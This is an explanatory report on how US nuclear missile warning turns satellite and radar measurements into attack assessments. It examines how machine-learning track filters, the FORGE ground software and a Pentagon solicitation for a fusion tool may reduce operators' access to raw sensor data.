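# Machine learning in nuclear early warning and operators' access to raw sensor data

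## How a missile warning is produced

Nuclear early warning means detecting a missile launch or attack in time for national leaders and their forces to respond. The United States uses satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust and large ground radars that detect missiles in flight. Software turns the measurements into reports, operators review the reports, and command centres judge whether an attack is under way. All of this is part of nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes NC3 as the infrastructure, protocols and systems that let national leaders keep control of nuclear forces. It cites an estimate that American NC3 comprises more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

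An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact, and a missile from a submarine may take less, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who had investigated a run of false alerts. They concluded that the military could not provide missile warning without computers and fast communications. Machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, is now being added to the older software. With either kind, an operator can have a conclusion but no practical way to check it against the raw sensor data, meaning the measurements before software interprets them. Whether an operator can check depends on their place in the warning chain, the sequence of sensors, processors, operators and command centres that turns a measurement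 into an attack assessment.

Most of the public record on this chain is American, and much of it is old or redacted. The fullest account of the procedures is US Strategic Command's Strategic Instruction 534-16, dated September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 through a freedom-of-information request. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), by the institute's director, describes the contents in detail and warns that a newer instruction may have superseded it and that much of the data-processing equipment may have changed. The instruction is good evidence of how the system's designers meant it to work, but weaker evidence of what a crew does today.

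### The satellites and radars in service

The Defense Support Program's satellites, first launched in 1970, provided the mission's infrared sensing for half a century. This kind of sensing is called overhead persistent infrared, or OPIR. The Space Force retired the last two satellites in September 2026 and moved them to a graveyard orbit, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026). The established system still in space is the Space Based Infrared System, or SBIRS. It has ten satellites and sensors, some of them mounted on other spacecraft, according to GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit for the US Congress. Several are in geosynchronous orbit about 22,000 miles up, where a satellite stays above the same part of the Earth. Others follow long elliptical orbits that keep them over the polar regions for extended periods.

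None of the successors to SBIRS should yet count as a replacement. Four Next Generation OPIR satellites are due to follow it; Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's satellites, listed the first geosynchronous one as complete and available for launch in January 2026. The Space Development Agency is building a network of at least 300 to 500 small satellites in low orbit, some to track missiles and some to relay data. Jewett (2026), in *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster*, reported that the batch from July 2026 was still going through in-orbit checks in late August. A constellation of 24 to 36 satellites in medium orbit is also planned. Low orbit brings the sensor much closer to the missile, but each satellite has a given patch of ground in view for only about ten minutes, and GAO notes that its speed over the surface makes it harder to separate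 a target from the background.

The 2011 instruction lists ground-based early-warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England, and an older ground-based attack-characterisation radar. The U.S. Space Force accepted another ground-based radar, the Long Range Discrimination Radar, for operational use in December 2025. Separate space-based sensors detect nuclear detonations.

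### From heat to track

When a missile lifts off, its exhaust radiates strongly in the infrared. Some of that radiation reaches a satellite's focal plane array, a grid of detector elements that converts infrared light into electrical signals to build an image. But USSTRATCOM's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), an earlier directive on warning for regional commands, classed the satellite data of its day as "non-imaging" infrared, so the raw measurement may be a stream of brightness readings that only a specialist could interpret, rather than something that looks like a photograph.

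Many things besides missile plumes are bright in the infrared. The 2011 instruction mentions aurora and solar glare, and the 2004 directive has a separate message category for explosions and fires. Aircraft afterburners also show up. The simplest way for software to find a plume is to discard every reading below a brightness threshold and record the rest as detections. Working systems use more elaborate filters, whose details are mostly secret, but they all need a cut-off somewhere.

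A hypothetical example shows the trade-off in moving the threshold. Suppose a sensor has a million pixels, its background noise follows a bell curve, and brightness is measured in standard deviations of that noise. A plume adds six units to the pixel it falls on. A false crossing occurs when noise alone exceeds the threshold *t*. A miss occurs when the noise in the plume's pixel is below *t* − 6, because the plume and noise together then stay below the threshold.

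| Threshold *t* | False crossings per frame | Chance of missing the plume in one frame |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 32 | 2% |
| 5 | about 0.3 | 16% |
| 6 | about 0.001 | 50% |

No threshold setting removes both errors, because changing the threshold reduces one and increases the other. A more sensitive sensor or a better filter can reduce both by making the plume easier to distinguish from the background. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the crews with irrelevant reports, and they called striking that balance "a continuing problem". If the first error reaches the end of the chain, it becomes a false alarm, the report of a launch or attack that did not happen. The second becomes a missed detection, a real launch that the system fails to report.

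Software joins detections from successive frames into a track, a series that it treats as one moving object. The invented sensor might be required to register a detection in three consecutive frames, each in the same pixel or a neighbouring one. Even at the low threshold of 4, random noise would then pass in fewer than three of every million three-frame sequences, while the plume would pass 93% of the time. These figures assume that the noise in each frame is independent, so they do not apply to a fire or a sunlit cloud edge, which stays bright from one frame to the next. Such persistent clutter can produce a false track, one that corresponds to no real missile.

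In the design GAO describes for the low-orbit satellites, an onboard processor turns raw image data into detections, and the detections into a two-dimensional track that records the object's position, motion through the field of view and brightness. The satellite then transmits the track to the ground in a standard message format.

A single satellite measures only the direction to an object, which could lie anywhere along that line of sight. With stereo coverage, two satellites watch from different angles, and software can intersect their lines of sight to compute a track in three dimensions. The 2011 instruction required stereo coverage of an entire area of interest for the satellite sensors covering it to be rated "green", or fully ready, for regional warning.

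### What kind of missile, and where is it going?

A track becomes useful to a commander once it has a missile type, a launch point and a predicted place and time of impact. Hart and Goldwater wrote that in 1980 the satellites' data was compared with infrared signatures from earlier Soviet launches. Missile types differ in how bright their plumes are, how long they burn and how the brightness changes as the stages separate. The type is then used to estimate the range. While the engine is burning, the heading and type give only a fan of possible impact areas. After burnout, a ballistic missile follows a predictable arc and the estimate becomes more precise, although by then the bright plume has gone. Hypersonic weapons manoeuvre inside the atmosphere, which makes the prediction unreliable, and GAO gives them as one reason for the new constellations.

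A classifier, which is software that sorts inputs into categories, assigns the type, such as missile or not missile, short-range or intercontinental. Engineers can build one in two ways. The first is to write the rules by hand, for example that a source counts as a long-range missile if it burns for more than a set number of seconds and climbs faster than a set speed. Anyone with the code can read such a rule, see which condition a doubtful case met, and debate whether the threshold is right.

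The other way is to train the program on examples. Engineers collect recordings of, for instance, past launches, fires and glints, and attach the correct answer, or label, to each. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers agree with the labels as often as possible. A neural network, the most common kind of trained classifier today, may have millions of parameters, and no single one corresponds to a condition such as a minimum burn time. The output is normally a score, such as 0.93 for "missile". Someone still has to choose the score above which the system raises a report, so there is still a trade-off between false alarms and missed detections.

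Training can find patterns that no engineer thought to write down, and it often outperforms hand-written rules when good examples are plentiful. But the program's behaviour depends on those examples. When live data differ from the training data, which specialists call distribution shift, good performance on the old data is weak evidence of good performance on the new. The signature matching of 1980 had elements of both methods, since people presumably chose what to compare and past launches supplied the values. Public documents do not show which method is used to identify a missile's type at each point in the American warning chain today.

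### Confirmation by radar

Infrared satellites detect a missile first, and radars detect it once it has climbed into their field of view. For a Soviet attack in 1980, Hart and Goldwater expected coastal radars to detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and northern radars to detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites did. They expected a final radar to detect the intercontinental missiles near the end of their flight.

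The delay allows time for a second kind of evidence. A satellite detects heat from a burning motor, while a radar detects radio waves reflected from a solid object. The two produce errors for different reasons. Sunlight on high cloud may look like a plume to an infrared sensor but gives no radar echo on a ballistic path, while an old rocket body in orbit gives a clear echo but has no exhaust. Warning officers call confirmation by two physically different kinds of sensor "dual phenomenology", and Hart and Goldwater considered it a fundamental feature of the system. Stereo infrared coverage gives less protection against false alarms, because two satellites viewing the same large fire will both detect real heat.

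Under the 2011 instruction, "warning coverage" for intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles meant the ability to detect a launch by both infrared and radar. Officers rated the two systems separately and rated a system green once it covered 75% of the threat area, so a green rating could leave up to a quarter of the area without one of the two checks. Dual phenomenology also offers no protection against faults that occur after the two data streams are combined. In June 1980, a fault in the equipment that passes on the combined result put missiles on command-post displays when no sensor had detected any.

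### The ladder of data

By this point the original measurement has passed through several forms, each more useful to a commander but harder to check than the last.

| Level | What it holds | What someone with only this level cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Image frame or radar return | Brightness readings or radio echoes, before software decides what they show | Whatever the sensor failed to record |
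| Detection | Time, position and strength of a signal that crossed the threshold | The surrounding scene, and anything just below the threshold |
| Track | Detections joined as one moving object | Whether the software joined the right ones |
| Typed event | A track with a missile type, launch point and predicted impact | How well the measurements fit the type, or how close another type came |
| Fused assessment | Several sensors or sources combined into one picture or judgement | Which sensor contributed what |

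Only the first level is raw sensor data. The order of the upper levels can vary. In the low-orbit design, a ground system fuses two-dimensional tracks from several satellites into three-dimensional ones, so some fusion (combining data from different sensors or sources) happens before there is a full estimate of the trajectory. Provenance, the record of which sensors and processing steps produced an output, can make up for part of the loss in the right-hand column by showing an operator where to look, but it helps little if the frames are gone or inaccessible.

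### The operator's release

The 2011 instruction divides the work of warning into three roles. Detection means identifying a launch, a nuclear detonation or another "mission event" against background noise and the known satellite population. It covers every step from image frame to recognised launch, whereas a detection on the ladder is a single threshold crossing. Discrimination means analysing events to separate those that threaten US interests from those that do not, though missile-defence engineers usually use the word for sorting warheads from decoys. Notification means sending the results to command centres, by computer or by voice.

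According to the passage Hayes quotes, each role involves a trade-off between performance and the rate of anomalous reports. Commanders can adjust the relationship, "but the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Official procedure therefore includes the same threshold problem, which is hard to reconcile with the document's repeated demand for "unambiguous" warning. Hayes thinks any design that relies on unambiguous information is likely to mislead, since information usually arrives degraded under stress.

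For SBIRS, a crew at the Mission Control Station at Buckley, Colorado, handles the reports, which go out over two networks with different standards. The strategic network, Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment, serves the President, the Secretary of Defense and other senior users, and its warnings must be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. The second network, the Theater Event System, serves regional commanders whose forces may be minutes from being hit by a short-range missile. These commanders had adopted a policy called "assured" warning, which puts the fastest possible report ahead of an unambiguous one and accepts more false reports, even though these may send troops to shelter unnecessarily. A false warning on the strategic network may reach a president. The instruction also uses "strategic warning" for intelligence, perhaps days ahead, that hostilities may be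 imminent, and Hayes objects to mixing the two senses.

Theatre and strategic warning have different standards but use the same satellites and control station. Hayes infers that bad data or a technical fault in this shared equipment could affect both kinds of warning at once. A threshold that suits a theatre commander is too low for strategic warning, so a machine-learning classifier that serves both networks needs either two settings or a second check before its output reaches the strategic network.

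The 2004 directive required someone to review each theatre event report for validity before its release to the tactical networks. Both it and the 2011 instruction also prescribe two-action release, under which an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, to send a missile message. The rule covers theatre elements in peacetime, but the site commander may reduce it to one action in a crisis or war. Hayes distinguishes it from the two-person rule. Its stated aim is to prevent inadvertent releases, and it probably works well against accidental button presses. It does almost nothing to prevent releases based on a mistaken belief, because an operator who trusts a false track will be just as willing to press the button a second time, and doing so adds no new evidence.

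### From the warning centre to the President

The release of a theatre report starts a telephone conference called "First Detect First Report". The unit that detected the launch announces whether there is one missile or several, the country of origin and, if the regional command wants them, the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center then polls the other units. In the 2004 script, each unit either concurs, reads out only the lines on which its own report differs, or has nothing to report. The centre finishes with a summary, which may leave out information it considers invalid. People on the call exchange descriptions of an event that has already been assigned a type, in a fixed format. If two units disagree, the call shows only which lines of their reports differ, and they would have to go outside the call to settle the disagreement from the measurements.

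The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace command, makes the assessment for attacks on North America. If a regional command cannot make its own assessment, Strategic Command makes it instead. According to Air University's *AU Space Primer* (2003), satellite reports at that time went to operations centres at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, an alternate warning centre at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, and forward users.

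The 1980 account gives the clearest description of how the process reaches national leaders, though titles and details have since changed. Duty officers at four command posts first held a missile display conference to evaluate the data. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started early steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the President, but none had taken place when the senators reported in October 1980.

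Their figures show how much sorting the people in the chain did. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 more on detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Four incidents over those eighteen months escalated to a threat assessment conference. No comparable count for recent years is public. According to a figure Hayes cites, an uneventful shift at Buckley now handles six to 20 missiles, and a wartime day can bring hundreds.

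In 1980, all four command posts received data directly from the satellites and from the coastal radar used to detect submarine-launched missiles. NORAD also sent its own analysis to the other three, so a duty officer at any of them could compare two separate computations of the same attack. Data from the remaining sensors went only to NORAD, and the other posts received only its results.

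## Where machine learning enters the warning chain

A claim that early warning uses "AI" may refer to something quite old, since computers were already sorting and combining American warning data in 1980. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, held an unclassified workshop with 30 people from government, universities and think tanks. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) presents the findings, which are that parts of the nuclear command system already use AI, mainly for early warning and signals processing. The paper says this is "classic" AI, which follows rules a programmer wrote, and gives the example of fusing data from several command centres for tactical early warning. It says only that the United States is "likely exploring" some uses of machine learning.

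Later in 2025, a supplier announced that warning software containing trained models had entered operational use. The table shows the situation in December 2026.

| Programme | Status and date | Trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based fusion of warning data | In use by February 2025 | No |
| FORGE processing software, theatre warning | Fielded; accepted on 23 September 2025 | Yes, according to the supplier |
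| FORGE for strategic warning | In development; due by early 2027 | Probably, if it uses the same software |
| False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning | In development in November 2023; due January to March 2025; entry into service unconfirmed | Yes |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Sought; offers due 24 September 2026 | Yes |
| AI analysis of a possible nuclear strike for national leaders | Proposed in public debate, early 2025 | Yes |

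### A filter for false tracks

The trained model with the fullest public description is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman has developed for the SBIRS satellites' ground system. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) gives the official account. Anita McCorvey, whose organisation maintains the missile-warning satellites and their ground equipment, came up with the idea with her team and entered it in a Space Systems Command competition for ideas that would help if the Space Force had to fight that night. The project won $3 million towards its total budget of $5.4 million.

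McCorvey's team counts over 6,500 possible missile events a month for crews to follow, with about 1,200 false alarms for each real one. Sodders does not explain whether the two figures count the same things. The false alarms appear to be false tracks that crews examine and reject, which are much less serious than a false report of an attack reaching a command centre. Such tracks can have natural causes. Albon notes that the old Defense Support Program satellites also detected forest fires and volcanic eruptions.

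The filter works on finished tracks, and Sodders writes that it will not disrupt the existing algorithms that produce them. The filter analyses dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and classifies the event as real or false. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, described the features to C4ISRNET in January 2024 as "profiles", meaning proven characteristics such as speed, shape and altitude. He did not define shape, but a missile seen from geosynchronous orbit is far smaller than one pixel, so he probably meant the shape of its path or of its brightness over time rather than its outline.

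Combining several features helps to distinguish a rocket from reflected sunlight. In a simplified case, a rocket starts near the ground, accelerates upwards and goes dark within minutes when its engine burns out. Sunlight on the edge of a cloud can be just as bright and may seem to move just as fast for a few frames, but it does not keep climbing. An engineer could write a rule for that. Rules are harder to write for unusual cases, such as when the speed looks right but the altitude is uncertain and the brightness flickers, and training on past examples may do better there. None of the public accounts names the type of algorithm, so it is unclear whether an engineer could check it by reading it, which is possible with a small decision tree but not with a large neural network.

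The examples come from archives of real and false SBIRS tracks, according to Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems*, an undated page on the company's website. Stengel said that when a country modifies a weapon or introduces a new one, developers have to add it to the training scenarios. Until they do, the filter has to classify the new weapon by its resemblance to older ones.

Sodders reports that in a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method could cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real event. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, gives the same figure for the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit. Northrop Grumman's page gives 70% and calls the project a "concept". The company does not explain the difference, which could come from a different data set, a different version of the method or a more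 cautious threshold.

Either figure would greatly reduce the crews' work, but the claim about real events matters more and is harder to assess. Sodders does not report how many of the 100,000 tracks were real, and keeping all of 50 real launches is a much easier test than keeping all of 5,000. Sodders also does not report whether the team tested the filter on tracks it had not used for training.

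### Does the operator still see the doubtful tracks?

A filter can remove a doubtful track from the screen, move it down a list, or leave it in place with a label. Sodders and McCorvey seem to describe removal. Sodders writes about reducing the false events "presented to operators", and McCorvey told her that eliminating irrelevant data was essential in a conflict. She wanted to minimise what operators have to read and evaluate, "so that all they have to do is make the final decision".

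Two months later Stengel described labelling. The system would indicate that a track did not seem to be a real missile but still show it to the operator, who would decide. He said he had "never heard of replacing the human in these scenarios". Neither he nor McCorvey mentioned ranking.

Both descriptions could be accurate if the software labels uncertain tracks and removes those with the lowest scores. The design may also have changed, or the two people may have been describing the same design loosely. But if every track stays on the screen, the 80% would have to be the share of false tracks that are labelled, not a cut in what operators see. The crew would then save time only by looking at labelled tracks less carefully, and the chance of noticing a real missile that the filter had misjudged would depend on how much attention operators still gave those tracks.

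Sodders expected Northrop Grumman's filter to gain operational acceptance by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025, and Reim wrote that operational use would start that year. None of these accounts confirms that it did. The filter was meant for the existing SBIRS ground software, which the Space Force is replacing with another company's product. The filter may have entered service and still be running, it may have moved to the new system, or the Space Force may have dropped it.

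### FORGE, the system that takes new algorithms

The replacement is the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution, or FORGE. Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, an official article from spring 2025, lists its four parts: a framework of hardware and basic software, the data-processing software, a control system for the satellites, and the ground stations. The framework works roughly like a phone's operating system. It takes in the data, supplies the computing power and gives applications a standard way to connect. Raytheon built the first version. Space Systems Command's *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award* records a $259 million award to SciTec in April 2025 to continue the work.

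SciTec also writes the main processing applications, which turn raw sensor data into tracks and provide the screens operators use. David Simenc, then a SciTec vice president, said in a company-sponsored interview with Breaking Defense, *A major overhaul is coming in software for missile warning* (2024), that the applications included modern image processing, signal detection and "AI/ML throughout the stack". He said these made the system more sensitive, so it would detect more threats, and stealthier ones, sooner. SciTec (2025) also used the phrase "AI/ML throughout the stack" when the Space Force accepted the software.

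The government's own announcements do not mention machine learning. Space Systems Command credits the software with better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection, and Space Operations Command, which ran the warning squadrons at the time, credits it with more speed and accuracy. SciTec has a commercial reason to use the term "machine learning", and "throughout the stack" could cover anything from a trained plume detector to a small tool for sorting maintenance logs. Some trained component is probably in operational use, but no public evidence shows which step it performs.

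The consequences of an error depend heavily on the step at which machine learning is used. Northrop Grumman's filter receives an existing track, so the track is still there to go back to if the filter is wrong. A trained model used for signal detection would work on the image frames, the lowest level of data. If it missed a faint plume, no track would form and the operator would have nothing to query. The reason for using such a model is that it could also find plumes that a fixed brightness threshold would miss.

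For now the fielded software serves theatre warning and intelligence more than nuclear warning. Its first user is the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley, whose centre supports theatre-level missions and technical intelligence. SatNews reported in *SSC Achieves Operational Acceptance of OPIR Battlespace Awareness Center OBAC on FORGE* (2024) that the centre accepted the bare framework in April 2024, when the framework performed in line with the older system. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron, whose mission Sodders calls "no-fail", is due to get FORGE by early 2027. Simenc had expected theatre use in 2024 and strategic use in 2026, so the programme has slipped by about a year. The programme is still growing. In *Firefly’s SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data*, Griffith (2026) reported in October that SciTec had added infrared data from geosynchronous orbit.

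It is easier to add new algorithms to FORGE than to the old system. The government owns the software, along with the tools and documents needed to rebuild and test it. Simenc said this would let any organisation with better technology for part of the processing chain contribute it. The Space Development Agency has already taken some of the modules for its own ground processing. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who managed the programme, told Sodders that "by design we should never be done". Constant changes mean that a bad classifier can be corrected quickly, but crews may also find that what they learned about the software's behaviour last year no longer holds.

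Groller also expects FORGE to take in data from ground-based early-warning radars, so that software can match an infrared detection from SBIRS with a radar track. SciTec is also involved in the radars. In August its parent company, Firefly Aerospace (2026), announced a $93.7 million contract to digitise ground-based radars and give them a common design. Digitising a radar does not in itself add machine learning. But dual phenomenology relies on the two kinds of evidence having independent errors. Although the sensors will remain physically different, the software that interprets their data could come to share code, training methods and a supplier. It is not public whether the engineers will keep the two data streams independent until they are compared.

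### What the Pentagon asked for in September 2026

FORGE mainly processes sensor data. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants a tool that would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds with geospatial data and classified intelligence reports to produce a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a solicitation for this tool, so it is evidence only of what the Pentagon wants. The tool would separate objects that fly close together, attribute events to particular actors or weapons, and revise its models of how weapons perform as new data arrived.

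DIU allows at most five seconds between the arrival of data and its display, and would prefer two. The normal flow would be about 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes a minute. At that peak rate, more than 400 megabytes would arrive in five seconds, far more than anyone could inspect. A sensor with a million pixels, at two bytes per pixel, produces two megabytes per frame, so the normal flow could carry only ten to fifteen uncompressed frames a minute. Most of the time, the tool would probably receive tracks, reports and selected images from other systems, while the full stream of raw sensor data stayed elsewhere.

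Several of the requirements would help someone check the result. DIU wants the outputs to come with transparent reasoning, a confidence score and data provenance. It also wants enough documentation for the government to evaluate the algorithms and the training and test data. The tool must also store and retrieve several years of data for analysis after an event. These demands are sensible and much more specific than anything in the public accounts of False Track Reduction. However, an operator who can see where a conclusion came from may still lack the time or the access rights to open the original data.

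DIU also wants visual displays for people and a fast machine-to-machine connection for "automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". It wants alerts to work whether an analyst approves each step, a person only supervises, or the process is fully automated. With full automation, another program would act on the confidence score, and people might not look at the provenance until afterwards.

The solicitation does not mention nuclear warning. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, links the solicitation to the missile and drone attacks in Ukraine and Iran and to the shortage of interceptors, which suggests that regional missile defence is at least as important a purpose as nuclear warning. But regional and strategic warning share equipment, so a tool bought for one could end up being used for the other. DIU says a successful prototype may lead to a larger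 production contract without further competition.

### Russia, China and the other nuclear states

Everything above concerns the United States. It does not show whether Russia, China or any other nuclear state has a trained model in its own warning chain, and it would be a mistake to assume that they have either copied the American programmes or avoided them.

The Federation of American Scientists invited two academic experts on China to its workshop. The published findings refer to the "potential application" of AI in Chinese nuclear command and control, but don't identify any system in service. Most of the discussion of China was about whether anything it did should change American choices. The findings also note that four of the five major nuclear powers had made political statements that humans should control nuclear decisions. These statements concern the decision to use the weapons,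 so a state could keep to one while using a classifier several steps earlier to filter which tracks its officers see.

The participants worried that states would assume the worst about what they did not know, for instance that a rival had connected automated launch to its early-warning system. A government that believed this could become more nervous in a crisis, even if the rival had only bought a better clutter filter.

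### Why the military wants it

The most practical argument for machine learning is the amount of data. The first low-orbit tracking satellites meant for operational use began launching in September 2025, according to GAO's *Can DOD’s Ambitious New Missile Threat Tracking System Deliver*, and larger numbers are to follow. Simenc said the new systems produce "more detections, more tracks, more false alarms" than the old sensors. Groller said the older ground system was not designed for the amount of data now reaching operators. Satellites can sort some of the data on board, but what they send must still be combined on the ground, and the Space Force can hardly add crews as fast as it adds sensors.

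More sensitive sensors add to the load, and Stengel gave this as a main reason for the filter. A better sensor makes any given plume easier to tell from the background, but the military uses the improvement to look for fainter targets. I-Connect007, a trade site repeating a release from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, describes the next geosynchronous satellites as built to detect missiles that burn faster and appear dimmer. In July 2026, GAO expected the first of these to launch no earlier than October. A system sensitive enough to detect dim missiles also picks up dim fires, reflections and aircraft, and there are many more of those than bright ones. The system has to sort them by more than brightness, because a stricter brightness threshold would also discard the dim missiles that the military bought the sensor to detect.

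Colonel Stevie Medeiros, the senior officer for the ground systems, told Sodders that some of the data earlier systems sorted may contain traces useful for other missions, and that better software could extract them. That is also a good reason to keep the raw sensor data, since nobody can reprocess what an earlier system deleted.

Another argument for machine learning is that it could save time. In a public debate that Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reported in early 2025, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro pointed out that every minute officers spend working out what is happening is one the President does not have for deciding. She argued that if software could recognise patterns, classify missiles and work out flight paths any faster, the United States should use it. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, had said the previous autumn that advanced AI and data analytics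 "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". His statement supported the technology in general but did not set out a plan to put a particular model into the warning chain.

The number of minutes that machine learning could save is uncertain. Faster software shortens the computing and the human review, but not the wait for radar, which was several minutes for intercontinental missiles in 1980. A large saving might therefore require leaders to act on the infrared assessment before radar had confirmed it, which would give up the main protection against a false alarm. Participants in the federation's workshop said that quick AI analysis may also encourage quick decisions, leaving leaders with less time. They noted other ways to gain decision time, some of which may carry less risk.

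Software might also detect faulty sensors. A model that had learned how a healthy sensor behaves, or how its readings usually compare with those of neighbouring sensors, could warn the crew when it began to drift. This use seems attractive because it would prompt the crew to check the data without hiding any of it. Northrop Grumman has not described this function for its filter, and DIU does not list it as a requirement. Monitoring the sensors would not have caught the fault of June 1980, which arose further along the warning chain.

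Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, argued against Mineiro that there is no training data for nuclear war. He expected AI to fail in conditions missing from its training data. This objection is strong against software that assesses a whole attack and weaker against a filter for single tracks. According to the Lockheed Martin release, SBIRS gave warning of hundreds of missiles in 2024 alone, so there are plenty of examples of individual launches. There are no examples of a large nuclear attack, when a strategic warning system would have to work with many missiles rising at once and some sensors might already be destroyed. Good results in filtering single tracks are therefore only limited evidence of how well software would assess a whole attack.

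The federation's workshop rated early warning among the lower-stakes uses of AI in nuclear command, well below planning, targeting and advice to leaders. Supporters of adoption can fairly cite this rating, but the workshop summary ties it to "classic" AI that combines streams of data. Participants were more concerned about outputs that support a rapid decision and that nobody can validate than about outputs that people can validate without time pressure. They counted real training data and a clear measure of success in a use's favour, and a trained track filter has both. In a nuclear alert, however, the filter would be working under severe time pressure, and an operator could validate its output only with access to the underlying measurements.

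## How sensor data moves out of the operator's reach

An operator can lose access to sensor data in three ways. The data may be destroyed with no copy left, as when a satellite extracts a track from an image frame and then overwrites the frame. It may be stored on a server or at another agency but never shown on the operator's screen. Or it may be shown in a form the operator cannot interpret, such as the internal numbers of a neural network. Destroyed data cannot be recovered. Access to stored data requires a connection or permission, and data that nobody on the crew can interpret requires different crew training or a different model.

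Each of eight steps in the warning chain can cause at least one of these losses. In the table, "documented" means an official or company account describes the step in the American system. "Projected" means the loss follows from how such software works, but no public document reports it.

| Step | Kind of loss | Can anyone reverse it? | Public evidence, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing on board the satellite | Destroyed, unless the satellite stores or sends the frames | Only while a copy survives | Documented as the design of the low-orbit satellites |
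| Filtering tracks before display | Stored but not shown | Yes, if the system keeps rejected tracks | Filter documented in development; removal from the screen unconfirmed |
| Fusion without provenance | Stored but not shown | Yes, if the inputs survive with a record linking them to the result | Fusion documented; missing provenance projected |
| Learned features | Shown but not interpretable | Partly, by testing the model | Projected |
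| Displays with only a label and a score | Stored but not shown | Yes, by changing the display | Projected |
| Machine-to-machine messages | Stored but not shown | The data, yes; an action already taken, perhaps not | Track messages documented; automatic action sought |
| Classification and ownership | Stored but not shown | Yes, with permission | Documented |
| Too little time or training | Stored but not shown, or shown but not interpretable | Yes, but over months or years | Unused data documented; loss of skill projected |

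### What the satellites send down

The SBIRS satellites send unprocessed sensor data to the ground, according to the U.S. Space Force's February 2023 fact sheet *Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS)*. They also detect events on board and send those detections alongside the raw data. Buckley Space Force Base's *Space Based Infrared System*, an older fact sheet, attributes on-board detection only to the geosynchronous satellites, so the ground stations apparently did all the processing for the sensors in elliptical orbits. Because the raw data reach the ground, engineers can run the same measurements through better software, and an analyst who doubts an event can in principle go back to them. However, neither fact sheet specifies how long the data are stored or whether the warning crew itself can open the frames.

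By contrast, each satellite in the Tracking Layer, the missile-tracking part of the Space Development Agency's low-orbit network, is designed to process its sensor frames on board and continuously send the resulting two-dimensional tracks to the ground, according to GAO. It sends raw data only "as capacity and bandwidth allow", which GAO calls "not the primary concept of operations". The ground therefore does not routinely receive the scene around an object. SpaceNews' *Fusion engine for missile warning lacks a government dataset* (2026) lists the agency's satellites with SBIRS among those designed to supply raw data. GAO's account is more reliable because it is more specific and draws on the agency's own documents and officials.

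Link capacity explains much of the difference. A sensor that takes ten frames a second, each with a million two-byte pixels, produces 160 megabits a second. A 200-byte track message sent once a second needs 1.6 kilobits a second, one hundred-thousandth as much. A low-orbit satellite is also in view of any one ground station only briefly, so the agency wants the satellites to pass data to each other by laser until one can reach the ground.

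The agency's demonstration satellites, which began launching in 2023, had two ground stations and no relay network. An operator's script had a satellite record for ten minutes and then transmit the recording as raw data. Getting the data to the ground took several days, which is acceptable for engineering work but too slow to be useful during an attack. In July 2026, 63 relay satellites were in orbit, half the planned number, and the laser links between them were still unproven, according to Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026). The network could carry many more frames if it works well, but if it works badly, tracks will presumably take priority over frames.

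The demonstration was also supposed to compare processing on board with processing on the ground. But one sensor contractor told GAO that its satellites had launched without the on-board software, and that the first received it only in March 2025, after nearly two years in orbit. By then the materials for the next two batches had arrived, which left little room to apply lessons to their design. Air & Space Forces Magazine has reported that the agency might have to fall back on processing the tracking satellites' data on the ground and sending it back up for distribution, and that this could delay warnings.

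On-board processing is most troubling when it causes a missed detection, because nobody then knows which frames to request. If the software wrongly joins two objects into one track, someone on the ground may notice the odd track. Pentagon officials told GAO that detecting targets in heavy clutter was the most uncertain part of the Tracking Layer. The agency developing the layer said its contractors had demonstrated clutter suppression from low orbit several times, for a range of targets.

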